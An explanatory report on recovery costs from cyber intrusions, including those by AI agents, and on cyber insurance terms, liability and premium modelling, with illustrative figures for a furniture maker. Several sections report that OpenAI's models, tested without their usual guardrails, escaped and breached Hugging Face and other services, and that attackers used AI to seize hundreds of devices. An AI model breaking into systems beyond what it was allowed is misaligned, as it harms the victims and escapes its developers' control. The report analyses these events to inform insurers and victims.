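| Under $250,000 | 33% | 2% |
| $250,000 to $1 million | 38% | 13% |
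| $1 million to $5 million | 19% | 34% |
| $5 million to $15 million | 10% | 51% |

One victim in ten accounts for half the money. The published median is exactly the midpoint of the $250,000 to $500,000 bracket, so Sophos probably used midpoints too. A median calculated this way changes only when it moves to another bracket, which would explain why it hasn't changed since the previous year's survey while the mean rose by 11 percent.

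The survey leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 or more than 5,000 staff, and intrusions that didn't involve ransomware. It includes attacks that the victim stopped before any data was encrypted, which made up 41 percent of the total. The question doesn't mention lawyers or compensation, so some respondents may have left them out. The answers also depend on what an IT manager knows about lost sales. Location also makes a large difference. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026) gives a mean of $2.51 million for US victims.

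Insurance claims are just as lopsided. NetDiligence, a US company that collects claims from insurers, published a new edition of its yearly study in September 2026, but the estimate uses the 2025 edition, which covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the average incident cost $264,000 for companies with revenue under $2 billion and $10.3 million for larger ones. The law firm MLT Aikins points out that the larger companies made only 2 percent of the claims but accounted for 51 percent of the cost. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) gives the number of claims in each group, and weighting the two averages by those numbers produces an overall average of about $520,000. Neither group can use that figure to estimate its own costs, because it is about twice the average for the smaller companies and a twentieth of the average for the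 larger ones.

For the same reason, insurers with different customers publish very different averages. Coalition's average claim in 2025 was $116,000, down 19 percent, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). At-Bay's was $221,000, its highest on record, according to its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Chubb's average for US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue was about $4.4 million.

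Claims data also mixes intrusions with fraud and business email compromise, which often leave few machines to rebuild. Stolen money and ransoms, which a recovery estimate leaves out, make up about a quarter of the losses that Verizon could classify.

However, insurance claims miss much of what victims lose. Verizon adds the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, back into its figures. But its figures still exclude losses that a policy doesn't cover or that exceed the policy's limit, and it describes its totals as a floor. Many losses may never become claims. *OT Cyberattacks Cost About $1 Million* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Claroty, in which organisations whose operations had suffered a cyberattack lost an average of $1.04 million. Only 23 percent of respondents listed an insurance claim among the results of their worst incident.

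### How much preparation saves

Suppose the furniture maker had prepared before the agents arrived. If it had defined its servers in code, rebuilding one would cost $1,200 instead of $4,000. If it had also kept a current list of which programs use each credential and could replace most service credentials automatically, the work would fall from 1,350 hours to about 350.

Rebuilding a server now costs only $200 more than inspecting it, so the company should rebuild all 120 and skip the inspections. That costs $144,000, less than half of the $300,000 it would otherwise spend on rebuilding some servers and inspecting the rest. The company closes for one day and works at half speed for two, which halves both the lost trade and the overtime.

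| Saving from preparation (illustrative) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Downtime | $335,000 |
| Rebuilds | $156,000 |
| Credentials | $100,000 |
| Lower cost of a possible repeat | $42,000 |
| Total saving | $633,000 |

The recovery now costs about $931,000, or 40 percent less. The investigation costs the same as before, and so do the lawyers.

More than half of the saving depends on reopening sooner. If the servers were ready in a day but the company still lost four days of trade, perhaps because nobody could tell which stock records to trust, it would save only about $274,000. Claims Journal's *After a Cyberattack* (2026) warns that a company can regain access to its systems long before it is working normally. Yet 86 percent of respondents in Cohesity's survey assumed that business could safely resume once core systems were back. A rehearsal should therefore end with somebody taking an order, making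 a chair and sending an invoice.

If the preparation costs $50,000 a year and has no other use, it pays for itself only when the yearly chance of an intrusion like this is above about 8 percent. Coalition's policyholders made claims at a rate of 1.54 percent in 2025, and most of those claims were for fraud and email compromise. Even if every claim were for an intrusion like this, the expected saving would be less than $10,000 a year. The attacks of autumn 2026 may have raised the odds, and a company closed for weeks would save much more than $633,000. But for most companies, the better reason to buy the preparation is probably that automated rebuilding and rotation also save work in an ordinary week.

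### Checking the estimate against real recoveries

Among Verizon's claims from companies with revenue between $25 million and $250 million, the median cost was about $96,000. About 97.5 percent of the claims cost no more than 2 percent of the company's revenue, which would be $2 million for the furniture maker. The contained intrusion costs twice the median. The agent intrusion is near the top of that range, and the version with late responders is above it.

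That is about where they should be, because few claims involve an intruder who has reached half of a company's servers, and the estimate includes uninsured costs that claims leave out. The $1.56 million figure is too high to use as the expected cost of break-ins in general at a company this size. The smaller companies in NetDiligence's data have an average revenue of $108 million, close to the furniture maker's, and their incidents cost an average of $264,000. The average for incidents that involved business interruption was higher, at $1.8 million over the five years and $630,000 in 2024 alone.

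The length of the disruption also looks reasonable. The furniture maker needs six working days to recover, and in the Sophos survey, 55 percent of victims had fully recovered within a week and 83 percent within a month. Excluding the risk of a repeat, lost business makes up 46 percent of the furniture maker's costs in the agent intrusion and 65 percent when the responders are late. In the large attacks with detailed accounts, that share ranged from 28 percent at UnitedHealth to 76 percent at Jaguar Land Rover. Four lost days may well be optimistic for a manufacturer.

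Losses can exceed the high estimate of $5.9 million. KNP Logistics, a British haulage company about the size of the furniture maker, collapsed after a ransomware attack in 2023, with the loss of about 730 jobs. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes research by Cyberwrite, a company that sells models for estimating such losses, which found that KNP's £1 million cyber policy was not enough to save it. The same research includes Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for Britain's National Health Service and put the impact of an attack on it at £32.7 million. Cyberwrite chose these cases because they were severe, and it warns that failed companies appear more often in public records because failure forces them to disclose what happened. Still, an estimate that only adds up hours and servers leaves out the possibility that a company this size loses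 everything, as KNP did.

### Errors that distort an estimate

The company's own staff time is the easiest cost to leave out, because no invoice arrives for it. In the agent intrusion, the IT staff's share of the investigation, the credential work and the data entry come to $200,000, or 14 percent of the bill before counting the risk of a repeat. The company would have paid many of these people anyway, but they would have been doing other useful work.

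The wages of idle factory workers, by contrast, should be left out of the estimate, because the $160,000 lost each day already includes the money that would have covered those wages. If the 600 staff cost $25 an hour, or $120,000 a day, adding four days of their wages would count $480,000 twice.

Survey figures can lead to another kind of double counting. Sophos asked victims to include downtime in their recovery costs, so its $1.7 million figure covers more than the technical work, and adding lost sales to it counts the downtime twice.

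The most serious mistake is to treat one famous case as the average. If Jaguar Land Rover's factories were back to normal by mid-November 2025, they lost the equivalent of about 38 full working days. Using 38 days instead of four in the furniture maker's estimate raises the total from $1.56 million to $7.4 million. But Jaguar Land Rover is only one of many manufacturers that criminals have attacked. *Half Of This Year's Manufacturing Ransomware Came From Groups* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company Black Kite counted 1,183 manufacturing victims of ransomware in the first seven months of 2026. A five-week shutdown belongs in the estimate as a rare, very expensive possibility with its own probability.

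## What cyber insurance pays for

The furniture maker's recovery from the agent intrusion cost $1.46 million, leaving aside the risk of a repeat. A fairly ordinary cyber policy might pay about two-thirds of that. The company would bear the rest, partly because the policy doesn't cover some of the recovery work.

A specimen policy from the insurer Tokio Marine HCC (2026) and Zurich's *Cyber Solution Policy*, both British, show where coverage has gaps.

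### The recovery bill, item by item

Zurich and Tokio Marine HCC both pay for outside specialists to find the cause and extent of a break-in. They also pay for lawyers to work out whom the company must notify, and for sending the notices. Zurich doesn't cover the wages of the company's own staff for this work, and Tokio Marine HCC covers only overtime for staff who answer questions from people affected by the breach.

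For data, Tokio Marine HCC pays to restore files and programs "to the same state and with the same contents" as before, for up to 12 months after the company discovers the problem. This coverage does include employees' time. The two policies differ on a destroyed AI model. Tokio Marine HCC covers the research costs of recreating data. Zurich pays to reconstitute digital assets but not to "research and develop" them, so a company that had to retrain a model might face a dispute over whether retraining counts as reconstitution or as research and development.

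The policies are poorly suited to covering credential rotation and precautionary rebuilding. Tokio Marine HCC's data recovery cover applies only if an outage or degraded service caused the damage or theft. An agent that copies a password store and leaves every system running may cause no outage or degraded service, so the company itself could have to pay for the rotation. The policy also requires "clear evidence" that each loss resulted directly from the insured event. Hugging Face rebuilt any machine it had doubts about, but doubt falls well short of clear evidence. An insurer might well accept such a rebuild on the responders' written advice, but the policy doesn't oblige it to.

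Coverage for replacement hardware is narrower than many buyers would expect. Tokio Marine HCC pays to replace equipment that malicious reprogramming has made unusable, up to 25 percent more than the cost of an equivalent. Cloudflare replaced its São Paulo equipment as a precaution, and a claim for that kind of replacement would probably fail because the equipment still worked.

Insurers measure a business interruption loss much as accountants do, but cover begins only after a waiting period, a set number of hours from the start of the outage. Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025), which insures a small English local authority, sets the wait at eight hours, and a US policy from BCS Insurance Company sets it at ten. Hours outside the working day count, so an eight-hour wait that starts on a Friday evening is over before anyone comes to work. If the outage starts when the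 furniture maker's only shift begins, the company loses a whole day's production before cover begins.

The cover is also limited in time. Tokio Marine HCC stops paying at most 30 days after the systems are restored, and sooner if the policy's own time limit runs out. Zurich pays until the company is back to roughly its normal level of operation, but for no more than 180 days. Cover that stopped 30 days after restoration would have excluded much of what Marks & Spencer lost by selling off surplus stock.

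Both policies cover ransoms and the cost of responding to a threat, if the insurer agrees beforehand. A ransom isn't part of the recovery cost, but it counts against the same overall limit, so paying one leaves less insurance for the rebuild.

The insurers also pay damages and defence costs if customers sue over stolen personal data. Neither policy is likely to cover claims from customers whose furniture arrives late, because both exclude most purely contractual liabilities.

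Neither insurer pays to make systems better than they were, except that Zurich covers "betterment", the unavoidable cost of standard advances in newer software or equipment. The exception doesn't apply to software that the company hadn't "reasonably maintained or updated", so a victim like the British Library, which had to replace systems too old to restore, could get little from it. Tokio Marine HCC covers "post breach remediation", but this means advice and training to prevent another breach, not the work of removing the intruder.

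### How much of one claim the insurer pays

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay, and a sublimit is a lower cap on one type of cost. The insured company first pays the deductible, which many policies call a retention. Some policies, such as the US form from Victor Insurance, set a separate limit and deductible for each type of loss. The parish council's policy has a limit of £250,000 for each item and the same limit for the whole policy, so one large item could use up all the cover.

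Suppose the furniture maker's policy has a $1 million limit, a $250,000 sublimit for rebuilding and data, a $25,000 deductible and an eight-hour waiting period. Suppose also that the agents' intrusion stops the company's systems at the start of the working day.

| Item | Stated loss | Loss the insurer accepts | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside responders | $140,000 | $140,000 | |
| Own staff's investigation | $25,000 | $0 | Ordinary wages |
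| Replacing credentials | $135,000 | $0 | Ordinary wages, partly precautionary work |
| Rebuilds, inspections and data | $340,000 | $250,000 | Sublimit |
| Lost trade | $640,000 | $480,000 | Waiting period |
| Factory overtime | $30,000 | $30,000 | |
| Lawyers and notices | $100,000 | $100,000 | |
| Compensation for late orders | $50,000 | $0 | Contractual liability |
| Total | $1,460,000 | $1,000,000 | |

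After the deductible, the insurer pays $975,000 and the company bears $485,000. The company could contest the insurer's refusal to pay for credentials, since Tokio Marine HCC's wording includes employees' time spent replacing stolen data. Even if it won, it would gain only $25,000, because that is all that remains under the policy's limit.

The limit matters much more if responders arrive a week late and the company loses another $800,000 of trade.

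| Situation (illustrative) | Stated loss | Insurer pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders on time | $1,460,000 | $975,000 | $485,000 |
| Responders a week late | $2,260,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,260,000 |
| Responders a week late, $2 million limit | $2,260,000 | $1,775,000 | $485,000 |

With the $1 million limit, the insurer pays only $25,000 of the extra $800,000, and the company pays everything beyond that. If AI agents make recoveries more expensive, a large part of the increase might therefore never appear in insurers' claims figures.

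Tokio Marine HCC's terms treat all events from the "same or related originating source or cause" as one event, with one limit, dated from the first discovery. If the agents return through a foothold that responders missed, the furniture maker would have only $25,000 of insurance left for another $1.46 million recovery. Renewing the policy in the meantime probably wouldn't help, because the second break-in would fall under the old policy year.

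### Whether it matters who sent the agent

Cyber insurance should cover a break-in by a criminal using an agent much as it covers any other break-in. Tokio Marine HCC's definition of a security breach includes "unauthorised access to, or unauthorised use of" the company's systems, whatever tools the intruder used. Zurich's definition refers to access by "an unauthorised person or persons", which includes a criminal directing an agent.

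If a state runs the agent, war exclusions may apply. Both insurers exclude losses from war and from a state's cyber operations within a war. They also exclude losses from a cyber operation outside war that has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's security, or on its functioning through damage to essential services. That last exclusion doesn't apply to computers outside the affected country. If a spy agency's agent quietly copied the furniture maker's designs in peacetime, none of these exclusions would apply and the company should still have cover. If the agent brought down the national payment system and the company's servers with it, the company might have no cover.

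Under Zurich's wording, the insurer also has to prove that a state was responsible, and it may rely on official statements, sanctions or criminal charges. Agents could make this harder, because a spy agency and a criminal gang can use the same model and leave similar traces. That uncertainty would probably help the policyholder.

An intrusion by a developer's escaped model is unusual because nobody meant to attack the victim. Under Tokio Marine HCC's definition this shouldn't matter, since access can be unauthorised without being malicious. An insurer using Zurich's wording could argue that a model acting without direction isn't a "person". That argument looks weak, because the company that ran the model may count as a person in law, and the policy separately covers unplanned outages, "however caused". That separate cover excludes voluntary shutdowns, so a victim that switched off its own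 systems as a precaution would have the most to lose if the insurer's argument succeeded.

### Silent policies, AI exclusions and explicit cover

A policy is silent on AI if it neither explicitly covers nor excludes losses involving AI. The best recent evidence on how common this is comes from a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson at the research organisation RAND, published on 16 September 2026. They read incident databases, lawsuits, state laws, and policy documents in SERFF, the system US insurers use to file policy terms with state regulators. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they divided insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that explicitly cover them, and a larger group that does neither.

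The researchers identified the excluding insurers directly from the filings but inferred the silent group by elimination. Filings also come mainly from the "admitted" market, where insurers have state licences and regulators review their terms, but insurers sell many cyber policies outside it. A filing shows wording that an insurer may use, but not how many customers have it or how the insurer settles their claims. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from the evidence that most insurers are silent, but the filings don't show how many policies are.

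RAND concludes that when a policy does not mention AI, cover is still possible but disputes are more likely. This is a bigger problem for a company whose own chatbot harms a customer than for one that an agent breaks into. Existing policies cover unauthorised access, so an insurer would need to find an exclusion to refuse a claim for the break-in.

*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) counts more than 60 property and casualty insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all of them use the exclusions yet. The most widely available wording, which the Insurance Services Office introduced in January 2026, has little to do with recovery costs. According to the law firm Fenwick, it applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. RAND has no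 data on how many insurers have adopted it, according to Hinton. The insurer Berkley filed a much wider exclusion for specialty policies, which applies to almost any use or development of AI.

In a cyber policy, an exclusion for any loss "involving AI" could apply to the attacker's AI even if the insurer was thinking of the customer's. Phillips warns that insurers could refuse claims simply because an AI tool played some part. His argument closely matches the marketing of Coalition, an insurer that sells explicit AI cover, but brokers have a similar concern. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the broker Marsh predicting "real confusion and uncertainty". Buyers should ask the insurer to limit any such exclusion to their own use of AI.

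Explicit cover removes most of this doubt. In March 2024, Coalition added "AI security event" to its definition of a security failure in some US and Canadian policies, for cases where AI caused a failure of computer security (Coalition, 2024). It has since put AI events into its base policy, and says it covers a security failure whether the attacker used an old script or a generative model. For the furniture maker, explicit cover would mainly avoid a dispute over whether the policy applies. It wouldn't raise the limit, shorten the waiting period or pay the IT staff's wages.

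*Underwriting the Agent Economy* by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommends that regulators push insurers to end silent AI cover by a fixed date. It focuses mainly on businesses' own agents, but the same deadline could force insurers to state in their policies how they treat an attacker's agents. The risk for policyholders is that some insurers would respond by excluding both kinds of agent.

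### Recovering the cost from the developer

The victim of an attack by a criminal's AI agent can rarely get any compensation from the criminal. The victim could sue the model's developer, but would have to show that the developer's safeguards were inadequate and that better ones would have prevented the loss. The developer could reply that the criminal would have used another model instead.

A victim has a better case against the developer if the model escaped. In a negligence claim, the victim would generally have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss of a particular amount. Proving who caused the July 2026 break-in would be easy, because OpenAI said that its models had done it. A claimant could also point to the decision to test models without their usual guardrails, which the law firm Clyde & Co describes in *When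 AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). The claimant could add that OpenAI resumed testing two days after it found an intruder in its package service. OpenAI could answer that measuring a model's full hacking ability requires turning safeguards off, and that it had tried to isolate the test.

Many legal scholars think negligence will usually be impractical to prove for harm caused by AI, because nobody can see clearly how a model reached its decisions. They favour strict liability, under which the developer would pay without proof of fault. Mark Geistfeld argues, in an abstract on LexBlog, that the usual analysis is biased towards strict liability. The difficulty of explaining a model's decisions seems to matter less when a model escapes from a test, because a court could judge how people set up the test without knowing why the model acted as it did.

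The type of loss may be a greater obstacle. English and US courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as lost sales, when no person or property was physically harmed. A US victim might instead use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows some claims for the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data, but generally requires intentional access. A court would then have to decide whose intention counts. Fortune (2026) describes the law as unclear on whether OpenAI's agents are an extension of the company. A victim that is also the developer's customer may have accepted a cap on damages in its contract. Foley Hoag's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) lists contractual responsibility among the open questions.

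Hugging Face hasn't tested these arguments. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". According to The Next Web, Delangue asked OpenAI for computing power and for the publication of the agents' traces, the records of what they did. Those records would be valuable evidence for anyone else with a claim, and OpenAI had found by 28 July that its agents had breached four other services. TechSpot suggests that releasing the traces could set expectations for later incidents, which may be one reason for OpenAI to hesitate. The separate lawsuit against OpenAI seeks a court order to stop its agents from hacking again. It isn't publicly known whether Hugging Face had cyber insurance or whether any insurer has sought money from OpenAI.

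An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the victim's right to sue, which lawyers call subrogation. The policy determines who is repaid first from any money recovered. Suppose the furniture maker's responders were a week late, the insurer paid its full $1 million, and the developer later pays a settlement that leaves $600,000 after legal costs. Under Tokio Marine HCC's terms, the insurer is repaid first, so it keeps the $600,000. Under Zurich's, the furniture maker first recovers its covered losses above the policy's limits. Those come to $865,000, so it gets the full $600,000.

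An insured victim also shouldn't negotiate with the developer alone. Tokio Marine HCC's customers must do nothing to harm the insurer's right of recovery. If a company dropped its claim in return for free computing power, its insurer might object that it had given away a right worth several hundred thousand dollars.

### Keeping the claim payable

A victim should contact its insurer on the first day. Tokio Marine HCC requires notice as soon as reasonably practicable and within 60 days of discovery, and it won't pay legal fees incurred before it receives notice. Zurich's final deadline is 60 days after the policy year ends, but it also expects notice as soon as reasonably possible.

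Zurich pays for investigators only if it has agreed to them in writing, and many insurers keep a panel of approved firms. If the insured company can't reasonably get consent in time, Zurich promises "retrospective approval" for a list of emergency costs. Without a clause like that, a company that hires investigators before getting consent may have to pay for them itself.

Coverage for a voluntary shutdown can also depend on who approves it. Tokio Marine HCC defines a voluntary shutdown as one based on "an Executive's reasonable belief" that it will reduce the harm, and executives include directors and the chief technology officer. An agent can encrypt a file system while they are all asleep. A company that lets software disconnect its servers automatically should therefore have a director approve the rule in advance and ask the insurer to confirm that it will pay for the resulting downtime.

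The company has to keep records while it is busiest. The useful ones include:

- timesheets showing who worked on which system, and why
- the responders' written reasons for each rebuild and each group of credentials replaced
- daily sales and production, with the same figures for earlier periods
- cancelled orders, and delayed orders that customers placed again later

Tokio Marine HCC requires a signed proof of loss within 90 days, and Zurich allows six months. A manufacturer could still be producing less than normal after 90 days, so it may need to ask for an extension before it knows the full loss.

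In a month like October 2026, the approved firms may all be busy. The company should then ask the insurer for another panel firm or, if none is free, for written consent to hire an outside firm at a stated rate. Zurich promises in its policy not to unreasonably withhold or delay this consent. A company that already has a response firm on retainer should ask the insurer, when buying the policy, to approve that firm. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers approve panels of AI incident specialists in advance, which would help only if those specialists weren't busy with the same wave of attacks.

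The insurer may still refuse to pay the outside firm's full price. If the furniture maker hires responders at $600 an hour instead of $350, their 400 hours cost an extra $100,000. But waiting a week would cost it $800,000 in lost trade, of which the insurer would pay $25,000. The company should hire the expensive firm even if it has to pay the whole difference.

A company that can't find an available recovery team should keep a log of every firm it called. Tokio Marine HCC pays for downtime only until the systems "could have been repaired or restored with reasonable speed". An insurer might argue that a better organised company would have reopened a week earlier, and a log showing that fifteen firms had no team available would help the company answer that.

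## Whether premiums and risk models should change

The furniture maker's insurer would pay $975,000 for the agent intrusion. Whether insurers should charge more depends on how often such claims arrive, how much each one costs them, and how many could arrive in the same week.

### How an insurer sets a price

The premium, which is the price of a policy, has to cover the claims the insurer expects, its running costs and the return its owners want on its capital. Capital is the money the insurer holds to pay claims in an unusually bad year.

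premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital

expected loss = frequency × severity

Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. If 2 percent of policyholders file a claim each year and the insurer pays an average of $400,000 per claim, its expected annual loss is $8,000 per policy.

| Change (illustrative) | Frequency | Average claim | Expected loss per policy |
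|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| Severity up 20% | 2% | $480,000 | $9,600 |
| Frequency up 60% | 3.2% | $400,000 | $12,800 |
| Both | 3.2% | $480,000 | $15,360 |

Both changes are within the range that response firms reported for October 2026, but one month of their workload is a poor guide to a year of claims.

Severity can also rise by 20 percent in a year for reasons other than AI. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that the median annual loss from a breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years, or about 20 percent a year. Coalition's average claim fell by 19 percent in 2025, so the trend depends heavily on whose losses one counts. An AI effect of 20 percent would be hard to detect in either set of figures.

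When losses become more severe, a policy's limit reduces the effect on the insurer. Suppose ten policyholders with $1 million limits suffer losses, five of $100,000, three of $500,000 and two of $3 million. Ignoring deductibles, the insurer pays $4 million, or $400,000 per claim, because it pays only $1 million on each of the two largest losses. If every loss grows by 20 percent, the insurer's payments grow by 10 percent, to $4.4 million. Assuming claims on 2 percent of policies, its expected loss per policy rises from $8,000 to $8,800. It would have risen to $9,600 if payments had also grown by 20 percent. The policyholders' own share of the losses rises by 30 percent, from $4 million to $5.2 million.

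That protection shrinks if customers respond by buying more cover. Raising limits to $2 million would increase the insurer's cost for the original ten losses by half, to $6 million, even if AI had no effect. The reinsurer Swiss Re thinks some of the largest buyers may not have enough cover, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Large corporates may have to double their cyber limits* (2026).

A deductible, unlike a limit, makes the insurer's payment grow by a larger percentage than the loss. If a policyholder with a $25,000 deductible loses $100,000, the insurer pays $75,000. If the loss is 20 percent larger, the insurer pays $95,000, which is 27 percent more.

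The effect of higher frequency depends on which claims become more common. Suppose there are now 16 losses for every 10 there used to be, and the six extra losses are $100,000 each. Frequency rises 60 percent, but the insurer's expected loss per policy rises only 15 percent, to $9,200. An underwriter who multiplied October's incident counts by last year's average claim could therefore overcharge badly, especially if most of the growth is in less serious intrusions, as Rapid7 found.

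### When many policyholders claim at once

Accumulation is the build-up of losses when one cause affects many insured organisations at once. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 of these policies and every claim costs it $400,000. It expects 20 claims a year, which would cost $8 million. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer will receive more than 32 in fewer than one year in 200. It therefore needs $12.8 million to cover its claims in all but the worst year in 200, which is $4.8 million more than it expects to pay.

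An event that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and strikes 200 of the policyholders would add an average of only $800 per policy to the insurer's annual costs. But in the year it happened, the insurer would owe $88 million on about 220 claims.

| 1,000 policies (illustrative) | Expected loss per policy | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated claims only | $8,000 | $4.8m |
| With a 1-in-100-year event striking 200 | $8,800 | $79.2m |
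| Same event, unrelated claims up 60% | $13,600 | $79.2m |
| Same event, but twice as likely | $9,600 | $79.6m |

The shared event raises the expected loss by a tenth and the capital needed more than sixteenfold. A 60 percent rise in unrelated claims adds a lot to the expected loss but nothing to the capital needed. So an insurer can't learn much about how much capital to hold from evidence that agents cause more claims in an ordinary year.

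If the insurer's owners want a 10 percent annual return, the extra capital costs $7,440 per policy, nearly as much as the original expected loss. Most insurers would pay less because they insure other things, such as houses and cars, and terrible years for storms and for hacking are unlikely to coincide. They can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why in a paper on insuring the agents that businesses deploy, and the same mathematics applies to break-ins. With unrelated claims, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy, a measure of how much it varies from year to year, falls from about $1,770 with 1,000 policies to $177 with 100,000. With a shared event, it never falls below

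√(q(1 − q)) × (average loss in an event year − average loss in other years)

where q is the yearly chance of the event. Here q is 0.01 and the two averages are $88,000 and $8,000 per policy, so the minimum is about $7,960, however many policies the insurer sells.

### How catastrophe models work

Insurers have seen too few cyber catastrophes to estimate from past claims how likely one is or how many customers it would affect. They instead use a catastrophe model, a program that simulates thousands of possible years.

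*AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes how CyberCube, which sells these models, builds each event from four parts: a threat actor, a method of attack, a single point of failure and a set of impacts. A single point of failure is a technology that many organisations depend on, such as a cloud provider or a widely used program.

The modellers first record which of these technologies each policyholder uses. They then list possible events and give each one a yearly probability. For each event in a simulated year, the model calculates which policyholders suffer a loss, estimates each loss, applies the limits and waiting periods in their policies, and adds up the payments.

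The most important fact about a cloud outage is usually how long it lasts. An outage that ends after seven hours may produce no business interruption claims under policies with an eight-hour waiting period. Outages can also happen without an attacker. In Reinsurance News, Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, points out that technical failures caused the outages at the security company CrowdStrike and the cloud provider AWS.

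Attacks on shared software are harder to model because the losses also depend on how many victims the attackers can handle. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 policyholders run the same file-transfer program with a newly discovered flaw. Criminals break into 20 of them a day until the companies install a fix on the tenth day, for a total of 200 victims.

| Break-ins per day (illustrative) | Days until the fix | Policyholders struck | Capital needed |
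|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | $79.2m |
| 36 | 10 | 360 | $142.6m |
| 36 | 5 | 180 | $71.3m |

If agents let criminals work 80 percent faster, the insurer needs 80 percent more capital. If the companies' own AI also halves the time they take to install the fix, the insurer needs slightly less capital than it did before either change. Much of the disagreement about premiums is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

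A large event can also cause a shortage of incident responders, like the one in October 2026. Catastrophe modellers call the resulting rise in costs "demand surge", which also happens when builders are scarce after a hurricane. If demand surge raised the 200 claims from $400,000 to $600,000 each, the insurer would need $118.8 million of capital.

### Which assumptions agents disturb

Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, reports that William Altman of CyberCube wants insurers to re-evaluate models that assume attackers have to be selective. He argues that attackers have had to choose their targets because their labour was limited, and that agents ease this limit. Suppose a criminal gang spends $40,000 on wages for each attack and one victim in ten pays a ransom. The gang loses money unless the ransoms it collects average more than $400,000,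 so it ignores small companies. If agents cut the cost of each attack to $4,000, an average ransom of just over $40,000 is enough to make a profit, and small companies become worth attacking.

According to Laux and colleagues, an attacker with little skill used AI tools in January and February 2026 to take over more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, not through a flaw in the devices. Someone without AI tools could have attacked any one of the devices in the same way, but probably wouldn't have had time to attack them all.

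Coalition's *After Mythos*, written in April 2026 after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, argues that criminals still have to launder money, avoid arrest and choose targets themselves, and that this slows them down. The ransomware gang that told a victim in October it was too busy to negotiate fits this view. A modeller might therefore assume that break-ins and data thefts will grow faster than completed extortion.

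Agents may also give companies less time to react, and Coalition expects mass exploitation to begin sooner after a flaw is announced. But it notes that mass attacks are noisy and attract a quick response, which is one reason insurers have survived earlier events that hit many companies at once, such as NotPetya and the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit. The other reasons it gives are attackers' limited labour, their slowness to adapt, and the variety of technology that companies use. Agents are likely to weaken the first two of these protections much more than the third. Laux and colleagues think AI may eventually reduce the variety too, because programmers who rely on AI tools will tend to use the same code libraries.

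Past claims are a less reliable guide to future ones if attackers' costs have changed. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose PC Industry's Glass Jaw* suggests that actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, consider revisiting their assumptions about how often claims occur, including those in catastrophe models. Claims records also may not show when AI was involved. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but it isn't in the top 20 in claims data. Allianz says insurers file most AI losses under other headings, such as cyber or product liability.

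A catalogue of criminals and spies would also leave out accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Laux and colleagues classify JADEPUFFER as "adversarial exploitation" but put the Hugging Face break-in under "automated decision failure", alongside an airline chatbot that promised a nonexistent refund. Hugging Face's recovery was far more like recovering from a criminal attack than dealing with an unwanted refund. A developer's escaped agents can also cause accumulation, as OpenAI's agents breached at least five services in July. For estimating recovery costs, it makes more sense to model an escaped agent as another kind of intruder.

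### The market in late 2026

The price of cyber insurance has been falling while the amount sold has grown. Swiss Re estimates that rates, the price of a given amount of cover, fell by about 13 percent worldwide in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026, according to Reinsurance News. The 2026 fall was the fourth in a row, although the US market has been steadier than Europe's. Insurers are offering more cover than customers want to buy.

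*Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) gives figures from the rating agency Fitch for the US in 2025. Total premiums rose by nearly 11 percent and the number of policies by about 34 percent, so the average premium per policy fell by about 17 percent. Some of that fall may be because the new customers were smaller.

*Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's found in September that AI had so far strengthened familiar attacks instead of creating new kinds, but could shorten an attack from weeks to hours. Moody's didn't expect fully autonomous, self-adapting malware for another three to five years. The July intrusions make that forecast look slow, although an agent that someone runs from a server isn't quite the same as malware that adapts by itself. The best-known figure for falling premiums comes from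 the broker Lockton, whose data show an average fall of around 11 percent in 2025 (Rosanes, 2026, *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem*).

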